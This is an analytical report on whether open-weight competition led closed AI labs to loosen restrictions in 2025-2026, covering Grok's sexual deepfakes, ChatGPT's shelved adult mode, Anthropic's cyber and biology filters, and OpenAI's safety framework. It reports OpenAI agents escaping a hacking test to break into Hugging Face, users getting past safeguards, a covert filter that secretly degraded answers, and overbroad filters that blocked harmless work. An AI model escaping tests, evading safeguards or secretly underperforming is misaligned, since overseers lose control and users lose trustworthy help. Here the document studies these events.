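Three million images in ten days is 300,000 a day. People posted about 55,000 images of all kinds a day to Civitai in 2023 and 2024, less than a fifth as many. The comparison is loose, because people who run open-weight models at home make many images they never post, but it still seriously weakens the baseline argument. Free software had been able to make sexual images of real people for more than three years, and a closed lab still added a great deal of harm by making such images easy for users of a popular social network to create.

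#### The limits that followed

X restricted some image features to paying users, though Virginia says people could still make abusive images afterward. On 14 January 2026, Musk wrote that Grok's adult setting should allow "upper body nudity of imaginary adult humans (not real ones)", as in R-rated films, with different rules where local law required them. xAI also pledged to do better, but in June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation still found explicit deepfakes on Grok.

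Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX and related companies on 23 November 2026, accusing them of misleading consumers about their safeguards. The suits also allege that xAI built Grok's "spicy" mode to produce nudity, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). X's safety team replied that its rules prohibit explicit images of real people without their consent, that users deliberately got around its safeguards, and that it had since tightened them. The courts have not yet ruled.

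The lawsuits could make loose restrictions expensive. Oregon can seek up to $25,000 for each willful violation, so 10,000 violations could cost as much as $250 million, though the court would first have to decide what counts as a violation. But xAI has also fought restrictions in court, and in October it blocked a Minnesota ban on tools that make explicit images of real people, according to gen-ai.news' *Elon Musk’s xAI Blocks Minnesota’s Landmark Ban on AI Nudification Apps* (2026).

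Open-weight competition explains little of this, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic faced the same open-weight models as xAI and stayed stricter. xAI differs in that Musk has argued publicly for letting adults see what they could see in a film, and that a permissive Grok stands out among closed models that refuse more. O'Shei accuses the company of removing safeguards to increase engagement and make its models look rebellious next to responsible competitors. If that is right, xAI was differentiating its product from those of other closed labs, as Shaked and Sutton's theory would predict.

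### The plan for erotica in ChatGPT

In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* says OpenAI meant to launch the feature in the first quarter of 2026. If the age check works, it makes this plan closer to vetted access than to a general loosening.

The revenue argument looks most plausible in this case. Closed models' share of role-play on OpenRouter fell sharply during 2025, and Altman made his announcement in the middle of that decline. A company that saw its customers leave for models that write erotica might well decide to let its own models write it.

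OpenAI justified its adult-content plan as "treating adults like adults", and repeated this even when it postponed the feature. Grok, a closed rival, already offered explicit material, and the role-play use that OpenAI had lost was probably not worth much money. OpenAI's view of adult users' freedom is therefore the better-supported explanation for the plan, though Grok probably added some pressure and open-weight models may have too.

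#### Why OpenAI shelved it

OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice. A spokesperson told Axios that other work, such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality, mattered more to more users, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*. In March 2026, OpenAI shelved the feature indefinitely after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cited the Financial Times.

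One problem with ChatGPT's adult mode was that its age check made too many errors, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026). The company was also turning toward business customers and coding tools. It already faced several lawsuits over deaths and mental health crises that plaintiffs linked to ChatGPT. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making a decision.

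In September, ChatGPT still had no launch date for its adult-content option and kept its existing limits on erotica, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). Meanwhile, on 18 August, OpenAI had launched a version for people aged 13 to 17 that restricts sexual and violent content more tightly, according to Elgan's *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (2026).

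Open-weight models remained at least as capable and permissive while OpenAI was changing its mind, so any pressure they put on the company to allow erotica would still have existed in March. Any such pressure was weaker than the objections of investors and staff, the risk to minors and the appeal of selling to businesses. The fifth premise of the revenue argument failed because the expected drawbacks outweighed the gain.

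### Civitai and the payment companies

Open-weight models can also face pressure to become more restricted. Most people find them through websites, and those websites depend on other companies for computing power and card payments.

In late 2023, after the news site 404 Media investigated abuse on Civitai, the platform began blocking requests that combined celebrities' names with sexual terms, and users complained about a new filter on adult images, according to 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse*. One user objected that adult content had made Civitai unique and that it was now like any other site. OctoML supplied computing power for Civitai's image generator, but Civitai soon announced that it had found another possible supplier and that adult images could return the next day.

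Payment companies were harder to replace. In the spring of 2025, under pressure from them, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also stopped creators from earning money from depictions of real people and made those depictions harder to find, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported. Even so, Civitai warned users on 20 May in *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025) that its card processor was about to drop it, and the processor left a day earlier than planned.

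Civitai then banned all models and images of real people, including innocent ones. In *Policy Update* (2025), it told users it had to make the change that week to continue talks with new payment partners. It also cited the Take It Down Act, an American law on intimate images that President Trump had just signed, and the European Union's AI Act. The cause is clearer here than in most of the closed labs' decisions because Civitai explained it. The company said it valued this content but gave it up to keep creators' income and access to the wider public.

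#### Where the models went

Users organized to copy more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face before Civitai deleted them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 percent of the number Wagner and Cetinic had counted on Civitai in January. Others may survive on private computers or in closed groups.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face by searching for terms often linked to abusive images. The number gives some idea of how many models the two sites would have to check, though a matching term doesn't prove that a model is abusive.

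Many Civitai users moved to a similar site, Tensor.Art. 404 Media (2025) reported that Tensor.Art also restricted adult content and depictions of celebrities in July 2025 because of pressure from payment companies, about two months after the same pressure reached Civitai. When most sites depend on the same few payment companies, a site has less to gain by being the most permissive.

In October 2025 Civitai split its service in two. A separate site, Civitai Green, would offer only work-safe material and accept credit cards, while the main site would remain "freedom-first" (Civitai, 2025). This resembles the plan of keeping a strict version as the default and a looser one for those who want it, except that payment companies decided which version could take cards.

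A closed lab that sold sexual images would also need card payments, so it would probably face some of the same demands. When Civitai removes a model or makes it harder to pay for, the open-weight alternative becomes less convenient for anyone who doesn't run models at home. Fewer customers then have a good reason to leave a strict closed lab, so the lab has less to gain by loosening its restrictions.

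## Cybersecurity and biology restrictions in 2026

If refusals cost closed labs serious money anywhere, it is probably in cybersecurity and biology. Restrictions in these areas affect security teams, hospitals and drug companies, which closed labs are eager to have as customers, whereas many of the people who want sexual images from an AI model are hobbyists with little to spend.

In June 2026 Anthropic released a model with unusually broad restrictions on cybersecurity and biology. Five weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which answered many requests that Anthropic's model would not, and by the start of September Anthropic had narrowed its restrictions twice. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether open-weight models lead closed labs to loosen their restrictions, but it is far from a clean one, because the US government, closed rivals and unhappy customers also put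 pressure on Anthropic in the same three months.

### The broad filters of June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different restrictions, on 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, but if a classifier flagged a request as related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. Mythos 5, which lacked Fable 5's cybersecurity filters, went only to a small group of organizations in Project Glasswing, a program Anthropic had started in April for defenders of critical software.

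Anthropic deliberately made the filters broad. Its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions to the older model. Anthropic was no longer sure that the narrow block was enough, partly because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that someone could also use to design a dangerous virus.

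The filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's hacking tests, although nobody tried to evade the filters in those tests. Anthropic concluded in its safety report that Fable 5 performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, which took over when the filters triggered.

At launch, Anthropic warned that the filters would also catch harmless requests and promised to narrow them as quickly as it could. Fewer than 5 percent of sessions involved a fallback, but many of those sessions probably came from people who work in cybersecurity or biology and constantly ran into the filters.

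Complaints began immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* described a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting of questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

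The angriest criticism was of a restriction that made Fable 5 give deliberately weaker answers, without telling users, when it detected work on building large AI models. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. According to Goldman, the critics included researchers who work on open models and safety experts who usually side with Anthropic.

By 11 June, Anthropic had apologized and agreed to make these limits visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8 as they did in biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so it takes longer to make robust, while a hidden one can be narrower and make fewer mistakes. Anthropic warned that the restriction might flag more harmless requests for a while. The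 change made Anthropic more honest with its users but did not loosen the restriction. It came within two days of the launch, so criticism alone could move the company quickly.

### A stricter hacking filter in July

On 12 June, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. The controls barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

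While the models were offline, Anthropic gathered good evidence for a baseline argument. It tested several less capable models on the same software, and Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too. Anthropic described the work as routine defense that its filters blocked only out of caution.

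Anthropic trained a stricter classifier, which blocked the behavior in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time but also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company therefore tightened restrictions on its public model for tasks that it had just shown a Chinese competitor's model could do. If it had followed the baseline argument, it would have left the filter alone.

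The government's power to take a model off the market explains this better than anything else. Anthropic had lost its best public model for 19 days, which probably hurt it more than frustrating some security customers would have. The administration put similar pressure on OpenAI, initially asking it to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until it could show that its cybersecurity safeguards were robust (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*).

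Anthropic also began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating how serious a bypass is. One of the four criteria is how far the bypass takes a user beyond widely available tools, including weaker AI models. This criterion applies the baseline argument, so the same bypass will get a lower rating as open-weight models improve, and a lab that follows the scale will treat it as less urgent. But the scale covers how a lab responds when its filter fails, not what the filter should block.

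#### OpenAI's program for security professionals

During Anthropic's dispute with the government, OpenAI gave security professionals more freedom. It runs a vetted-access program, Trusted Access for Cyber, and offers a specialized model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, only to security companies and researchers it has approved. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* reports that OpenAI made this model more capable and more permissive. The new version scored 85.6 percent on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws, compared with 81.8 percent for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

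OpenAI also started a partner program that let security companies build GPT-5.5, with Trusted Access, into the products they sell. Until then, approved organizations had mostly used OpenAI's cybersecurity models on systems they owned or had permission to test. Through the partners' products, companies that had not joined Trusted Access themselves could also benefit from the model.

These changes, which came several weeks before Kimi K3, expanded access for vetted users but did not change the rules for the general public. Anthropic and OpenAI were already competing to supply defenders, and Anthropic's absence from the market gave OpenAI an unusually good opportunity to win some of them.

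### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In July, Hugging Face disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's and had escaped from a test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's security team first tried to analyze the attack with a closed model from a leading American lab, which it did not name. The model's safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own computers to examine more than 17,000 records the agents had left behind, Forlini reported.

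Accounts differ on how much GLM-5.2 helped. Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the company had contained the attack "very quickly using this model". The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel later read the two main investigations, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research, and found no evidence that open models had provided any significant defense in real time. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, concludes that Hugging Face mostly used GLM-5.2 after the attack to find out what had happened.

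The timing hardly matters for the revenue argument, because a customer who needs to investigate a break-in will switch models as readily as one who needs to stop it. The timing matters more for the claim that American safeguards left a company defenseless during an attack, which the evidence does not support.

Hugging Face might have preferred an open-weight model even if the closed one had answered its requests. Records of a break-in can contain passwords and private data, which a company may not want to send to an outside supplier. According to ChinaTalk, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 concluded from the episode that it matters whether a company can run and control a model itself, not whether the model is Chinese or American. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also praised open models for letting his team work "without asking anyone's permission". He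 had a commercial reason to say this, since his business depends on open models, but loosening a closed model's restrictions wouldn't have met the need for a model the company could run itself.

#### The reaction in Washington and at OpenAI

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, used the incident to attack the restrictions. He wrote that there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway, and that the limits only made American companies less competitive. This combines the baseline argument with the revenue argument. A month earlier, the administration had taken the opposite approach, removing Fable 5 from the market because its safeguards seemed too weak.

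In *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Soni and Singh reported fears that the restrictions would drive customers to Chinese companies, but not how many customers had left. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst they interviewed from the investment bank Baird, agreed that the safeguards had given competitors an opening. He thought removing the safeguards was the wrong response, and recommended giving different users different levels of access.

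On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into Trusted Access for Cyber. No other case links a closed lab's decision so directly to a customer that had just turned to an open-weight model. But OpenAI's agents had caused the break-in, so it had a strong reason to help even if GLM-5.2 had not existed. OpenAI gave Hugging Face vetted access and did not change the rules for everyone else.

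### Kimi K3's missing safeguards

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Before the planned release, Britain's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and to carry out attacks without objection.

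Kimi K3 was less capable of developing exploits than the strongest models. It scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, which measures progress toward a working exploit, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. On 41 tasks involving flaws in a component of the Chrome browser, it never reached the final stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest comparison models reached it on 20 tasks on average.

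TechInformed points out that the institutes tested the closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards switched on. The much higher average that Shen reported for the top American models therefore reflects their capabilities rather than the help an ordinary customer can get from them. A customer without vetted access might well have got more help with an exploit from Kimi K3 than from a more capable closed model.

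For hacking, Kimi K3 therefore seems to have been in the range where, in the worked example, a lab faces the most pressure to loosen its restrictions. If competition from open-weight models was going to make Anthropic or OpenAI drop their restrictions on exploits, the months after K3's release were a likely time for it.

The narrowing gap also gave closed labs a reason to help defenders sooner. Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discussed AISI's warning that defenders had little time to prepare. Early access helps vetted defenders prepare in that time, while dropping the public filters would shorten it.

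Open-weight developers were becoming more cautious too. After finishing GLM-5.3, Z.ai waited two weeks to publish the weights and at first gave the model only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. GLM-5.3 had scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, higher than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot later removed hacking data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These precautions are weaker than a closed lab's, and Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control GLM-5.3 once the weights were public. But any caution by open-weight developers makes their models a slightly worse alternative for customers frustrated by closed labs' restrictions.

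### What the labs changed after Kimi K3

Between late July and October, OpenAI and Anthropic made five notable changes to these restrictions. Most gave vetted users more access or made a filter more accurate. Only the September change clearly allowed the general public to do something Anthropic had deliberately blocked.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces Trusted Access for Hugging Face | Vetted access |
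| 7 August | Anthropic cuts biology fallbacks by about 85% | Mostly a more accurate filter |
| 21 August | Anthropic offers Mythos 5 through security tools | Wider access with limited outputs |
| 1 September | Anthropic cuts hacking-filter interruptions by about 60% for some users | Part accuracy, part loosening |
| 6 October | Anthropic expands its program for security professionals | Vetted access |

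#### Biology questions

On 7 August, Anthropic replaced Fable 5's biology filter, a classifier that learns from written rules about what to allow and what to block. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules to describe harmless uses in detail. Anthropic asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research.

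In Anthropic's tests, about 85 percent fewer biology requests went to the fallback model. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and help doctors with clinical questions. It still sent requests involving virology, toxicology or the design of molecules to the fallback model, so it was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

The update mostly improved accuracy, as with the hypothetical chemistry classifier that stops blocking students, but it may have added a little risk. Anthropic had been blocking many questions that were very likely harmless in order to catch the dangerous ones close to them. The update blocks fewer of these questions, so the classifier's mistakes may let more dangerous ones through.

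The fallback model had also improved. Flagged biology requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and to the newer Opus 5 by August. Anthropic says Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and would be less help to a malicious user. Still, each upgrade to the fallback gives people more help on the topics the filter covers, and few outsiders would think to count it as a change in restrictions.

#### Mythos 5 inside security tools

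Two weeks later, Anthropic opened Mythos 5 to many more defenders without letting them give it instructions directly. Business customers could use it through Claude Security, a product that scans their own code for flaws. They received a list of flaws, severity ratings, and suggested fixes that a person had to approve, but they couldn't ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk arises when a user can steer the model toward harmful uses.

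Unlike vetted access, this approach restricts the model's output more than who can use it. It lets a lab sell its strongest hacking ability to customers it has not checked closely, which is a way to keep those customers that the worked example did not include.

A code scanner would not have solved Hugging Face's problem, however, because the company needed to question a model freely about an attacker's behavior. Anthropic was also working with security companies to put Mythos 5 into their products, some of which handle incident response. A customer with an unusual problem would still have to get vetted access or use an open-weight model.

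#### Looking for software flaws

The most revealing change came with Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60 percent fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity filters. The company presented this as a reduction in false positives (harmless requests blocked by mistake). But it also said that some of the drop in interruptions came from a new rule that let the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws in software, though not to develop exploits for them.

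In June, Anthropic's explanation of its filters divided requests into probably harmless, ambiguous and clearly dangerous ones. It put searching for security flaws in the ambiguous group, which it blocked intentionally. Nine weeks later, it called the same requests false positives. Anthropic had changed which requests it allowed, but it described the earlier blocks as mistakes.

Anthropic apparently still considered these requests risky when it permitted them. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the capabilities a security team uses to find and fix a flaw could also help an attacker exploit it. The September change was therefore partly a real loosening, although Anthropic reduced the danger by continuing to block requests to write exploits.

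It also kept the block on penetration testing, which means attacking a system to test its defenses, and on scanning compiled programs, which don't include readable source code, for flaws. Developers normally have the source code of their own software, but someone attacking a company's product often does not, so the new rule favors people working on their own programs. However, anyone can read the source code of open-source software.

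The 60 percent figure probably makes the change look larger than it was, because Anthropic measured it against Fable 5's safeguards after tightening them in July. Suppose the original filter interrupted 100 sessions in a sample and the July filter interrupted 150 in the same sample. A 60 percent cut would leave 60, which is only 40 percent below the level at launch. These numbers are invented, but Anthropic says in its safety report that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It also says that it chose a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking, and that Fable 5.1's filters still triggered more often than those on Opus 5.

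### Vetted access in the autumn

On 6 October, Anthropic merged its programs for security professionals into an expanded Cyber Verification Program. Its partners in Project Glasswing had found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). All three tiers of the new program include Mythos models.

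The Defense tier covers work such as analyzing malware and responding to attacks, and would probably have suited Hugging Face in July. The Red Team tier adds authorized penetration testing, and only organizations can apply for it. The Specialized tier has the fewest restrictions and is for a small group that tests systems such as power grids and flight controls. Anthropic and the US government jointly vet each member of that group.

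According to the October announcement, Anthropic's models for the general public still had filters that "block most cyber work". The September change had lifted restrictions on only one kind of cyber work.

The Defense tier is the most likely of the three to become too easy to join, because individuals can apply, including independent researchers and bug bounty hunters. Anthropic also accepts applicants who have only a Pro subscription. Claims Journal mentions a record of reporting flaws as one qualification for researchers, which is a stricter test than ticking a box on a form. How strict the tier is in practice depends on how many weak applications Anthropic rejects.

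Two days after the expansion, Anthropic (2026) began offering free security scans to open-source projects and sending engineers to help protect power, water and transport systems. It said its partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the overall risk enough, because checking and fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it.

Biologists waited longer than security professionals for looser restrictions. At the June launch, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers would face fewer restrictions within weeks. By 1 September, it had enrolled only the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which it developed with the US government.

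Access was much the same in November, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.2. Only vetted organizations could use it, through either the cybersecurity or the life sciences program, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Its price started at $8 per million input tokens, 20 percent less than Mythos 5 had cost in June. OpenAI had continued its own specialized line with GPT-6 Cyber. Anthropic's comparison listed GPT-6 Cyber at 61 percent on a hacking test and Mythos 5.2 at 76.3 percent, but each lab used different tasks, so the scores are not directly comparable. Going into December, both companies were still developing separate models for security work instead of giving all users the same freedom.

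### Whether open-weight models caused the changes

The timing fits the claim that open-weight models were responsible. Anthropic changed its biology filter 22 days after Kimi K3 appeared, allowed searches for software flaws less than four weeks later, and expanded vetted access in October. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* describes the September release as an effort to keep customers.

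But on the day it launched the filters, Anthropic had promised to narrow them, and there were loud complaints by the next day. It had also told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve the safeguards over time. The biology update took several weeks of rewriting, consultation, retraining and testing, so Anthropic may well have begun it before Kimi K3 came out. Kimi K3's release could have sped up the update, but Anthropic would very probably have made it anyway.

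Comparing tasks gives better evidence than timing does. In cybersecurity, the pattern fits the idea that competition from open-weight models loosens restrictions. Anthropic began letting the public use its models to find flaws, a task that open-weight models also did well. Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws as Fable 5 in the Amazon case, and GLM-5.3 beat Fable 5 on a test of finding known flaws. Anthropic continued to block turning flaws into working exploits, a task on which Kimi K3 was far behind.

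However, the same line also separates defense from attack, because programmers have to find a flaw to fix it but often do not need to build an exploit. A lab could have drawn the line in the same place without considering Kimi, and Anthropic justified the change by its value for defense. The baseline argument may have contributed, since Anthropic had already collected the evidence for it, but the company had tightened the filter in July despite that evidence.

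Anthropic's biology restrictions are evidence against this effect of competition. Anthropic opened medical and educational questions to the public, but it kept its block on research that could help someone make a weapon and took months to build a vetted program for scientists. If it were following open-weight models, professional biology should have been among the first things it opened, because Kimi K3 had done well on a computational biology benchmark where Fable 5 mostly refused to answer. Anthropic evidently worried more about a catastrophe than about losing scientists as users.

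Competition between closed labs explains some of the rest. OpenAI had made its specialized model more permissive in June, and Anthropic was under pressure to match what OpenAI offered defenders. By September, observers also expected OpenAI to release its next flagship model soon and Anthropic to file to go public. Perla's users could have replaced Claude with another closed model as easily as with an open-weight one.

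Anthropic also competed on price and privacy. With Fable 5.1, it charged 75 percent less for rereading text the model had already processed, which lowered the cost of typical work by about a quarter. It also offered business customers stronger privacy. Anthropic would have had less reason to make these concessions at the same time if it had believed refusals were its main commercial problem.

The progress of open-weight models probably had its clearest effect on vetted access. In August, Anthropic said that Project Glasswing had given defenders time to fix flaws before models with similar abilities became generally available or reached malicious actors. Faster progress in open-weight models leaves defenders less time, which strengthens the case for quickly giving more of them access. Expanding access for this reason is a response to open-weight models, but it is motivated more by concern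 about attackers than by fear of losing customers.

Competition from other developers led Anthropic to add restrictions in one area, distillation. Since Fable 5 launched, Anthropic has routed suspected attempts to distill it to Opus 4.8, and it made Fable 5.1 even harder to distill. Anthropic argues that a competitor could copy Claude's abilities and release them without adequate safeguards. It also has a commercial reason to stop rivals such as Moonshot from catching up by copying its models.

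## Safety policies that depend on what other developers do

Anthropic and OpenAI have both included versions of the baseline argument in their safety frameworks, the public documents in which they set out which abilities they consider dangerous and what precautions they will take. The argument is that a lab may permit what people can already get elsewhere. However, Anthropic chose not to use this argument when it tightened Fable 5's hacking filter in July 2026.

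### OpenAI's clause on other developers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. An ability is High if it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It is Critical if it creates a new kind of threat, for example by letting a model plan and carry out attacks on well-defended computer systems by itself. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with High abilities until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Critical abilities also require safeguards during development.

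Section 4.3, on marginal risk, allows an exception. It applies if another frontier developer develops or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that this could greatly increase the danger to the world and limit what its own safeguards can achieve. Once it has rigorously confirmed that this has happened, it may require weaker safeguards in the same area, on three conditions:

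- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported the next day that critics of the clause had focused on OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements". That line comes from *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's announcement of the new version. The following sentence in the announcement gives the conditions for an adjustment, so quoting the line alone makes OpenAI sound freer to change its requirements than it is.

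Section 4.2, which is less noticed, may give OpenAI more freedom. It lists four things that the company's Safety Advisory Group considers when deciding whether safeguards are good enough, including the baseline risk from other developers' models. The three conditions of section 4.3 don't apply there, so the group could accept somewhat weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without announcing that it had lowered any requirement. OpenAI does promise to publish information about the safeguards on High models, which would give outsiders some chance of noticing.

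OpenAI decides whether a model's biological abilities are High by comparing the model's help with that of tools available in 2021. A model rated High therefore stays High even after rivals catch up with it, and only the decision about safeguards depends on what else people can use today.

### What safeguards still prevent

For a lab to be right to lower its safeguards on these grounds, four premises have to be true:

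1. Another model gives dangerous help of about the same quality.
2. The people who would misuse the lab's model can use the other one, and would.
3. The harm that the safeguards still prevent is smaller than the harm they do to honest users.
4. Lowering them doesn't lead other developers to become less careful.

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the first two. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a closed model, its safeguards stop 95 of them, and anyone who gets the model's full help succeeds. If there is no other model they can use, five people succeed, and dropping the safeguards would let the other 95 succeed too.

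Now someone releases an equally capable open-weight model that 80 of the 100 can run. Those 80 succeed whatever the closed lab does. The lab's safeguards still stop 19 of the other 20, so 81 people succeed. If the lab dropped its safeguards, all 100 would succeed, so the safeguards now prevent 19 successes instead of 95.

The closed lab's safeguards prevent more successes if the open-weight model is weaker. If *r* is the share of people who can and will use the open-weight model, and *q* is their chance of success with it, the safeguards prevent 95 × (1 − *rq*) successes.

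| Open-weight model | Share who use it (*r*) | Chance of success (*q*) | Successes the safeguards prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 95 |
| Much weaker | 80% | 25% | 76 |
| Weaker | 80% | 50% | 57 |
| Equally capable | 80% | 100% | 19 |
| Equally capable and easier to use | 95% | 100% | About 5 |

The share of people who use an open-weight model may be far below the share who could. If only 40 of the 80 took the trouble to set up the equally capable model, the closed lab's safeguards would prevent 57 successes, as many as if the open-weight model were half as good. Ease of use made a similar difference with Grok's image editor on X.

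Whether preventing 19 successful misuses justifies the safeguards depends on what the misusers are trying to do. Suppose refusals cost honest users $500,000 worth of work. If the misusers are fraudsters who would each steal $10,000, the safeguards prevent losses of $950,000 before the open-weight model arrives and $190,000 afterward. The lab should therefore keep the safeguards until the model arrives and then drop them.

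The answer changes if the harm is as severe as those OpenAI's framework covers. If the 19 people together have a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $200 billion in damage, the expected loss is $200 million, or 400 times what the safeguards cost honest users. The baseline argument therefore suits common, limited harms much better than the catastrophes for which OpenAI wrote it. Anthropic's choices in 2026 fit this fairly well, since it let the public look for software flaws but kept blocking biology that could help someone make a weapon.

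### How one lab's cut becomes another's baseline

The fourth premise is harder to test because it concerns what other developers do next. Suppose three closed labs have safeguards that stop 95, 90 and 60 percent of misuse attempts. If each lab were willing to make its safeguards slightly weaker than those of its weakest rival, the strictest lab might lower its rate to 55 percent. The lab at 60 percent could then cite that change to justify dropping to 50, and the other labs could respond in the same way.

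OpenAI's promise to stay more protective prevents this spiral among labs that keep it. The labs at 95 and 90 percent could each drop to 61, just above the lab at 60, but no further, so neither would set a new low for others to cite. But the promise still lets every other lab drop almost to the level of the least careful one.

That can do a lot of harm even though each lab remains stricter than the weakest. If 100 misusers each try both the lab at 95 percent and the lab at 60 percent, and their chances of failing at each are independent, 43 get help from at least one. If the stricter lab drops to 61 percent, about 63 do. The drop would be harmless only if everyone who could get past the stricter lab's new safeguards could already get past the other lab's.

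The promise to stay more protective requires very little of a closed lab when the other model is open-weight. Anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so its safeguards stop almost no determined misusers, and a closed lab that stopped 5 percent would still be more protective. The condition that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk matters much more. In the example where 80 people can run an equally capable model, dropping the closed lab's safeguards entirely would raise the number of successes from 81 to 100, or by 23 percent. Most people would probably call that meaningful, but OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase would count.

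A lab could also weaken its safeguards in four small steps, letting through about five more people each time, and call each increase of around 6 percent insignificant. To prevent this, OpenAI would have to compare each change with its original safeguards, which the framework doesn't require.

### The release of gpt-oss

When OpenAI decided to publish the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it compared the model with what was already available. Under its framework, releasing weights counts as deployment, and testing before release should include fine-tuning (further training) because people could fine-tune the model to misuse it.

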